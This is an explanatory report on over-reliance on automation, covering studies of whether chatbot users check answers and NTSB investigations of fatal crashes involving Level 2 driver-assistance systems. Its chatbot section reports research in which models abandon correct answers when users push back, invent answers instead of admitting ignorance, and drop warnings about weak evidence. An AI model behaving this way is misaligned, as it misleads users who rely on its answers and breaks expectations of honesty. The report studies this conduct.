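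The experiments also ruled out the usual ways of checking. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded students who admitted looking things up. Normally, people can search the web, ask a friend or try the answer out. They also choose their own questions, and they may take more care when a mistake would have worse consequences than losing a few cents.

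### Do people check in ordinary use?

Most people do not open the sources an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that when Google shows an AI Overview, a written summary above its search results, users click on a source cited in it in 1 per cent of visits. They click on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there is no summary.

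*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the desktop browsing records of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website from 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The comparison is uneven because some ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, and many people use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a letter, where there is no source to open.

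People click on references more often in a research setting, but still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, participants hovered over about 22 per cent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 per cent. Rates for the other chatbots were lower. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when the chatbot's references were less accurate.

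These records make it unlikely that people routinely check chatbots' answers against the cited pages. But failing to click a source does not prove that someone relies too much on the chatbot. Someone who asks when a shop closes has little reason to open the source, and someone who knows the subject can judge the answer without it.

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking within users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic used software to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced a piece of work such as a document, an app or code. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question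 Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

Users may assume that work that looks finished doesn't need checking. But they may also check it in ways the conversation doesn't show, such as running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Facts may also matter less when the task is to design a web page. The differences are small, and Anthropic did not test what caused them.

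The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and participants with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

### Which features of an answer make people accept it?

People accept more wrong answers when a chatbot argues fluently. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues with 420 students, some had a conversation with the chatbot and others saw only a line that named one answer as correct. On the last question, where the chatbot was always wrong, 42 per cent accepted its answer after a conversation and 17 per cent after the single line. In another of their experiments, chatbots persuaded 83 per cent of people and human advisers persuaded 65 per cent.

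Explanations make people accept more of a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found this in an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). When an explanation contradicted itself, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations can therefore help people catch an error, but only if the error shows in the explanation.

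In the same experiment, **citations** made people less likely to accept wrong answers. They can help only if people look at them or become wary when a source is poor. Among the six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, those that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5, for example, cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro but made more mistakes.

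**Stated uncertainty** makes people agree with the AI less often, mostly when it is wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as the one in the title, people agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

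**Agreement with the user** makes people surer of what they already think. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI's recommendation. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed, but hardly ever when it agreed, and its agreement made them more confident. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether good and bad advice had different effects. But agreement would presumably also reassure someone whose first diagnosis was mistaken. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though they did not vary it experimentally.

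**A human-like voice** made no detectable difference to how participants responded to advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues delivered half of the recommendations in an expressive voice with breaths and hesitations, and the other half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants heard a marked difference between the voices. The study cannot show whether a voice affects responses to right and wrong answers differently.

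### What do developers ask of their models?

Leading developers publish rules telling their models to be open about uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible replies to a question with a definite answer, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

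Both documents also address dependence. OpenAI added a rule in 2025 against encouraging users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's constitution allows people to rely on Claude for work they cannot do themselves, such as writing code, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. These rules mostly concern users' longer-term interests, so the rules on uncertainty matter more for someone about to accept a single wrong answer.

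Models do not always follow the rules. Marcoccia and colleagues give examples of ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inventing answers to their film questions when "I don't know" would have been better, though these examples don't establish how often this happens. Okumura's four models also dropped most of their warnings about weak evidence when asked for practical advice.

OpenAI's rules also tell models not to agree with users just to please them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well several models hold to a correct judgement when a user contradicts it with a false claim. Each model abandoned between 13 and 27.5 per cent of its correct judgements. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, did so in 18 per cent of trials. Simply asking "Are you sure?", which adds no new information, changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. A chatbot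 may therefore apologise and change its answer when a user questions it, even if the first answer was right.

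## How has over-reliance contributed to deaths on the road?

A driver may have only seconds to notice an automated system's mistake. The NTSB has investigated several fatal crashes in which a car was steering itself and the person responsible for watching the road did not react to a hazard. Its findings are much firmer than most accident records because investigators used data from the cars. In most of these crashes, they also found other causes, such as alcohol, speeding or another road user's mistake.

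### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with the hands-free system BlueCruise steering and controlling its speed. The driver, a 44-year-old man, was on his way home to Houston and following directions on the central dashboard screen to a charging station. He had owned the car since it was new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He had no record of crashes or traffic offences, and the police who assessed him at the scene found no sign of intoxication.

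A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane ahead of him. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was light. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda in time and moved quickly into the right-hand lane. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed before she saw the crash in her mirror.

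The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. The table covers the last half-minute. Apart from the 1,300 feet, the distances are calculated by assuming a steady speed of 74.7 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | About 3,200 feet | The car warns the driver to look at the road |
| 12 seconds | 1,300 feet | The Honda comes into view |
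| 8 seconds | About 880 feet | The car warns him again |
| 5 seconds | About 550 feet | The detailed record of his gaze begins, with his eyes on the screen |
| 0.2 seconds | About 22 feet | He glances at the road for the last time |
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | The Ford hits the Honda at 74.7 mph |

Each warning comes after the driver has looked away for at least five seconds without a break. The driver must therefore have looked away at least 13 seconds before the impact, when the Honda was not yet in view, and kept looking away until the second warning.

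In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

Glances this short are rarely enough to recognise a stopped car at night. Its tail lights look much like those of a moving car until the driver notices the gap closing. Drivers on an empty motorway also don't expect a stopped car, which makes them much more likely to miss it. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards.

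Drivers also react more slowly after looking away for longer. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens found that drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. When they looked for less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions.

The driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, according to notes by Ford's staff, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this, just as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study remembered cues that had not been there. Without the gaze record, investigators would have had little evidence against his account.

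### Why did the car not brake?

Two systems could have slowed the Ford for the Honda. BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from the car in front, and automatic emergency braking is meant to act when a collision is imminent. A third system, forward collision warning, could have alerted the driver.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Radar is good at measuring an object's speed but poor at telling a stopped car from a fixed structure. The system is more likely to pick out the wrong object at longer distances, and a fast car has to pick out its target from further away. Ford judged that braking for a false alarm was more dangerous than failing to brake for a stopped vehicle, because the vehicle behind might run into the car. It told the NTSB that it believed the rest of the industry weighed the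 risk similarly.

That is a defensible reason for the limit, but drivers had little chance of learning about the limit, because the manual did not mention it and experience could mislead them. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The limit therefore does not apply to a car that slows to a halt in a traffic jam, and a driver who has often seen the Ford stop behind such cars might reasonably expect it to stop for any car.

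Emergency braking was switched on but did not act. The system brakes only when the radar and camera strongly agree. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at motorway speed. Safety tests did not cover this situation when the car was made. US government tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went no faster than 25 mph, and the European equivalent went up to about 50 mph. The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected in San Antonio saved no data from the crash, so nobody knows whether they detected the Honda.

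Even late braking could have saved the Honda driver. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began to brake hard 146 feet away, a little over a second before impact. According to a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, this lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to have emergency braking that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the cars will have to brake, but the standard does not specify by how much.

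### Was it over-reliance?

The San Antonio crash meets all four conditions for counting a harm as over-reliance. The system reached a limit, and the driver had 12 seconds to see the Honda. He did not watch the road long enough to notice it. A driver who had looked up at the second warning and kept looking would have had about 880 feet to brake or change lanes. The woman ahead of him avoided the Honda, which shows that an ordinary driver could.

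The third condition is open to some dispute, because people also look at navigation screens when they are steering by hand. No record can show what this driver would have done without BlueCruise. But someone steering by hand at 75 mph who looked away for about half of a 30-second stretch would probably drift out of the lane and have to look up to correct it, and BlueCruise removed that reason to look up by steering for the driver.

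The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because he relied too much on the automation. It based this on his long glances away, the two warnings and the evidence that he understood how BlueCruise worked. It also listed the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause, along with the Honda's position in the road.

### Philadelphia, eight days later

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mustang Mach-E ran into two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia while BlueCruise was on. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The crash killed both men. The Prius driver was standing beside the Hyundai, and the Hyundai driver was getting out of it.

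Over-reliance was one of several causes of this crash. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that the 23-year-old driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though the test could not show how recently.

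Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned her to look at the road. Its camera recorded her as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds, but a photograph it took two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera could not distinguish looking at a phone there from looking at the road.

She also had less time than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, so the Hyundai would have been in view for about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have blocked her view for part of that time. The Ford's recorder kept only the last two seconds before impact, so investigators could not tell when the other car had changed lanes. They still judged that an attentive driver keeping to the limit would probably have had time to see the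 hazard and start to avoid it.

The driver might well have hit the Hyundai even without BlueCruise, because she was drunk and doing 72 mph in a work zone. Crashes involving drunk drivers accounted for about three in ten US road deaths between 2020 and 2023. The main evidence of over-reliance is that she was probably using her phone while the car steered. The NTSB included over-reliance in the probable cause, together with alcohol and distraction, but nobody can say how much difference over-reliance made.

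The car also allowed her to speed. Ford offers cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and the driver can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB counted this design as a contributing cause.

The driver's prosecution is unresolved. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman who used hands-free driving system in fatal DUI crash on I-95* (2024) reported that she turned herself in to face charges including homicide by vehicle and drunk driving. Her lawyer argued that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that her intoxication caused the deaths, according to the Associated Press's *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024). If the court accepts that argument, BlueCruise's role may matter at trial.

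FOX 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2* describes a later hearing. The judge dismissed an evidence-tampering charge because police could not show who had remotely locked Patel's phone, but allowed the other charges to proceed. Patel's lawyer disputed the prosecution's estimate of her blood alcohol. In late March 2026, Newsday (2026) reported that the case was still pending and had no trial date.

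### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned across a highway without giving way, and a Tesla Model S ran into the side of its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on, but Tesla had not designed it to respond to crossing traffic. The NTSB found that both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash.

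Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. This does not prove that he was looking elsewhere, because a person can watch the road without turning the wheel. The car had no gaze camera and the driver did not survive to be interviewed, so the NTSB inferred his inattention mainly from his failure to react to the lorry. It attributed that inattention to over-reliance on Autopilot.

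In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier between the highway and an exit. The driver did not correct it, and he died after the car hit the barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB found that he had probably been playing a game on his phone. The impact was worse because the highway authority had not yet repaired the cushion in front of the barrier, which an earlier crash had damaged.

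The driver had told his family that Autopilot had veered at the same place before. People who over-rely on a system have often never seen it fail, but he apparently had, and he still looked away there.

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system failed. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

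The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators and counter their complacency, and noted that Herzberg had crossed the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

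### What recurs

| Crash | What the system failed to handle | What the person was doing | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | A trailer crossing the road | Unknown, but did not react | The lorry driver did not give way |
| Mountain View, 2018 | A lane beside an exit | Probably playing a phone game | A damaged crash cushion |
| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian with a bicycle | Looking at a phone | Uber's poor oversight, and where the pedestrian crossed |
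| San Antonio, 2024 | A stopped car | Looking at navigation | The Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's drunkenness |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Two stopped cars | Probably using a phone | Alcohol, speeding and Ford's speed settings |

In each case the system encountered something it could not handle, and the person did not intervene in time. Other drivers had just avoided the stopped cars in both Ford crashes, so the hazards were not especially hard to notice. The same pattern appears in a 2019 crash near Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla ran through a T-junction into a parked SUV, according to WYSU's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

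According to the NTSB, drivers learn from experience which stretches of road a system can manage, such as a straight motorway with little traffic, and stop watching there. It states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two Ford crashes or in the earlier Level 2 crashes it investigated. The evidence for this is good in the San Antonio crash, where the driver had owned the car from new, but weaker in the Philadelphia crash, where investigators could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car.

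Most of the crashes also depended on some other bad luck or bad behaviour, such as a drunk driver stopping in a live lane or a lorry failing to give way. This helps explain how people can neglect the road many times without consequence.

The NTSB found over-reliance in every crash with a Level 2 system that it had investigated before the Ford cases. These crashes are not a representative sample, because the NTSB investigates only a small number of road crashes and tends to choose those that raise a wider safety question, so over-reliance may not contribute to every crash in which such a system is on.

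### Katy, June 2026

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been driving itself, but a driver's word is not enough to show that the system was in control. By early July, the authorities had charged him with manslaughter (Chen, 2026, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*).

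The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, but Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies it as Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. With either system, a driver can press the accelerator to make the car go faster than the system would.

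On this evidence, the Katy crash does not count as harm from over-reliance. The first condition is that the system erred or reached its limit, but the known facts suggest that the driver pressed the accelerator. They do not explain why. He may have mistaken it for the brake, and drivers who do this can sincerely believe that the car accelerated by itself. A driver facing a criminal charge also has a reason to blame the software, and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a reason to blame the driver. Data from the car can help settle such disputes if the car recorded them and investigators can read them.

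### What can US crash totals show?

NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems since July 2021. Manufacturers must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had at least one of these consequences:

- someone died or went to hospital
- it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away

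By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of all crashes reported. No other carmaker had reported more than 99, and nine had reported fewer than ten each. Ford had submitted 35 reports, three of them about fatal crashes. Two were the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and the third involved a Ford pickup truck.

These figures do not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other carmakers'. Tesla's cars send the company data after a crash, and 83 per cent of its reports began this way. The data Ford collected from its cars did not include whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB got in touch. More than half of new 2023 cars from a group of large carmakers that excluded Tesla could keep themselves centred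 in a lane, so the NTSB concluded that other companies' crashes were probably going unreported.

A fair comparison would also need to account for the miles people drive with each system on. Suppose one carmaker reports 100 crashes in a billion miles and another reports 10 crashes in 50 million. The second has a tenth as many crashes but twice the crash rate, 0.2 per million miles compared with 0.1. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report these miles, but the published crash counts do not include them.

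**Missing records** make individual crashes hard to classify. When it announced its findings on the Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) said that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data during a crash. The mandatory standard for crash recorders covers data such as speed and braking, but not whether the car was steering itself. Without Ford's help, neither the local police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes. NHTSA had planned to propose adding such data to the standard, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record whether their main safety systems were active in the 30 seconds before a crash.

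Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the crash reports that exist. NHTSA publishes much of the information, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential. Tesla has done this with its written descriptions of crashes, which might show what the driver was doing. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three further fatal crashes from federal filings and raised the same problem of redacted records.

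### From "engaged" to "caused by over-reliance"

Even a complete count would not show how many people had died because of over-reliance. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, so the total can include crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind or the car's own driver had already taken over. The Katy crash could count too, even though the driver had overridden the system. A clear case of over-reliance may also go unreported, as the San Antonio crash would have if its driver had not posted about it.

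NHTSA came closest to separating these cases in an Autopilot investigation it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot. It excluded about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were too poor. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes, compared with 29 in all 956.

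The 14 deaths are a better estimate of the harm from over-reliance than the 29, but not an exact count. Some of the inattentive drivers may have been asleep or drunk, and might have crashed an ordinary car too. NHTSA may also have excluded some genuine cases because the evidence was incomplete. The investigation covered only one company's cars, up to August 2023, so it does not give a national total.

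NHTSA's special investigations are more detailed but cover fewer crashes. Since 2016, its teams have examined more than 40 Tesla crashes in which they suspected a driver-assistance system was in use. Investigators can inspect the car, download its data and speak to witnesses, so they have a much better chance of establishing what the driver was doing. But the agency chooses which crashes to investigate, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common over-reliance is among drivers in general.

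NHTSA's inquiries into possible defects have a different purpose, which is to determine whether a system is unsafe and needs a recall. In January 2025 it stepped up an inquiry into BlueCruise that covers about 129,000 Mustang Mach-Es, after the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. It opened one into Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, into reports that the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Over-reliance can contribute to a crash even when the system is defective, because an attentive driver might have caught the system's mistake. But even an attentive driver may not have time to react in thick fog or when the car suddenly runs a red light.

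## Can a driver supervise a car that mostly drives itself?

Drivers can supervise a Level 2 car, but many become worse at it once they are used to the system. Cameras in test cars have recorded ordinary people eating, using their phones and taking both hands off the wheel while the car steered. Warnings restore drivers' attention only briefly. There is little evidence that these cars crash less than similar cars with good automatic brakes.

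### What do drivers do while the car steers?

Much of the evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and its partners at the AgeLab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them on motorways. Volvo designed the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel.

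Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their time each group spent on tasks that need eyes and hands, such as eating, using a phone or adjusting the car's controls.

| When the group drove | Weeks 1–2, by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
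| Before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In weeks 3 and 4, all three groups did more of these tasks with Pilot Assist on than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes this as the pattern for the whole study, but in weeks 1 and 2, the people who drove before the second update did fewer of them with the system on.

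Their later increase was measured in weeks 3 and 4, when these 20 people used Pilot Assist for only about 1.6 hours in total, so a few long spells of eating could have changed the result. The evidence is better for the nine people who drove after both updates, who used the system for about 26 hours. From the start, they were busy with something else for roughly a third of the time they used it.

The software updates may explain some of the differences between groups. After the first, the automatic steering cut out less often, and the second made the warnings more urgent. The NTSB cites the study as evidence that drivers do other things more often when a system steers for longer without a break. Reagan was more cautious about the differences, telling IIHS that "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes". The last group had also received different training and drove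 more on motorways.

Automatic steering seems to distract drivers more than automatic speed control. In weeks 3 and 4, every group did fewer non-driving tasks with adaptive cruise control alone than with Pilot Assist. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy uses only the cruise control in her own Level 2 car. She explained in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026) that she avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted".

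IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier result from the Volvo project. After a month, the ten people in the table's top row were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand. The increase sounds dramatic partly because hands-free driving was rare to begin with. In the later analysis, the ten drivers had both hands off 6.2 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, compared with 0.6 per cent when driving by hand.

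Experienced users may look away as soon as the system is on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a 2021 study of 16 Tesla owners by Morando and colleagues, found that they looked more at the central screen or downward immediately after switching on Autopilot. Hands-free driving also rose by 32 per cent. Some owners may switch the system on because they already want to do something else, in which case it makes distraction easier but isn't the only cause.

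How long drivers look away from the road each time also matters. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* drew on 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off. With the system on, drivers looked away for longer at a time, and fewer of those glances were related to driving.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers in their first session paid more attention to their surroundings with a Level 2 system than without one. After six to eight weeks of practice, attention with the system on had fallen significantly on the simpler of the study's motorway routes. Recordings of brain activity showed no matching fall in mental workload, so drivers were not simply disengaging.

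### How quickly can drivers respond?

Drivers who look back at the road need time to work out what is happening. The NTSB notes that in Horrey and Wickens's simulator, the hazard appeared only after drivers had looked up, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. Those who had just taken a long look away responded with about half a second to spare on average. They were driving by hand, so the experiment measures the effect of looking away and not any further effect of automation.

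People also recognise hazards more slowly when they don't expect them. Wolfe and colleagues showed people brief clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers just under half a second. But when hazards were rare, in an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people often missed them. A Level 2 car deals with most hazards itself, so its driver probably comes to expect very few that need a response.

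Drivers can take over fairly fast when the car prompts them to. In a month-long trial on public roads, 14 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise. After the system prompted them to take over, they began to steer in an average of 1.8 seconds with a hand on the wheel and 2.4 seconds without. At 75 mph, a car covers about 66 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds. The drivers also looked at the road less after the prompt than before it, because many checked the instrument panel, perhaps to find out what had gone wrong.

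A system that has not detected a stopped car cannot alert the driver to take over, so the driver has to spot the problem alone. Even a driver who is watching the road may not act. The NTSB cites a study by Victor and colleagues in which people saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it. An eye-tracking camera would probably have rated them as attentive.

### How does the car check that the driver is watching?

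Driver monitoring systems infer attention from the driver's hands or eyes because no car can measure it directly. Many systems measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel steady on a straight road may apply too little torque to register, and a driver can also move the wheel while looking at a phone.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded how often torque sensing misjudges people who are holding the wheel. The 14 drivers they studied were new to Tesla's Autopilot and drove 2020 Model 3s, which did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. In about half of the first-stage warnings that went no further, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the warning came. If warnings often come when drivers are already doing what the car asks, drivers have less reason to take them seriously.

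A camera that follows the driver's eyes and head gives more direct evidence of attention, but the carmaker still has to decide what counts as looking away. In the San Antonio crash, every brief look at the road restarted the Ford's five-second countdown to a warning, although none lasted long enough for the driver to recognise the stopped car. His last three looks at the navigation screen each lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds, too short to trigger a warning. The NTSB concluded that a monitoring system needs to account for the pattern of looks over a longer period.

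In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in front of it. Investigators confirmed this with another driver in a car of the same model. The NTSB still considered Ford's approach an improvement on torque sensing alone.

### Do stronger warnings and lockouts work?

Escalating warnings change what drivers do, but drivers may learn to do just enough to stop the warnings instead of watching the road. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers covered 12,161 miles using Autopilot over a month. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it displayed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added tones, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

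The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. The table shows the estimated number per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on.

| Type of warning | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 | Up 26% |
| Went beyond the first stage | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% |

Drivers learned to respond before a warning escalated, but they triggered more warnings. Around the first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

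IIHS president David Harkey compared this to training people to believe that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The figures on where drivers looked are less clear. In week 4, drivers looked down or over their shoulders 9 points more but at the car's screen 8 points less, so the time they spent looking at the road probably changed little.

The warning also worked against its purpose by appearing on the Tesla's central screen, which drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 56 per cent of the time while the warning was on, compared with 77 per cent just before. A warning that sounds from the start, or appears in the driver's view of the road, might avoid this.

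Autopilot locked out four of the 14 drivers, a total of 16 times. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, which suggests that a few people need much firmer limits than everyone else. Nine lockouts came in the first week and only one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues took as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. But the evidence is weak, because so few drivers were locked out and the study had no comparison group driving without lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened.

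Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings should start earlier and escalate faster, and that a car could take a driver's previous warnings on the same trip into account. Nobody has yet shown that these changes would make people watch the road more.

**Shared steering** aims to keep drivers involved without relying on warnings. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems that IIHS studied stop centring the car when the driver does this. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours Ford and Nissan's approach. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues in which a car that was easier to steer by hand kept to its lane less precisely, but its drivers, who could feel that the steering was imperfect, stayed more engaged. This benefit disappears when the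 driver's hands are off the wheel.

### What do safety ratings test?

IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in 2024. It tests whether a car detects when the driver is looking away from the road or holding an object such as a phone, and how quickly and forcefully the car responds. According to Cars.com's *Study: Most Automaker Partial Automation Driving Systems Need Improvements*, none of the first 14 systems earned the top rating of good. One was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

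The systems differed widely in how quickly they responded to an inattentive driver. In one test, the driver looked away while holding a foam block in both hands. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that Lexus's Teammate gave audible and visual warnings after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of warning within the first 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than a quarter of a mile.

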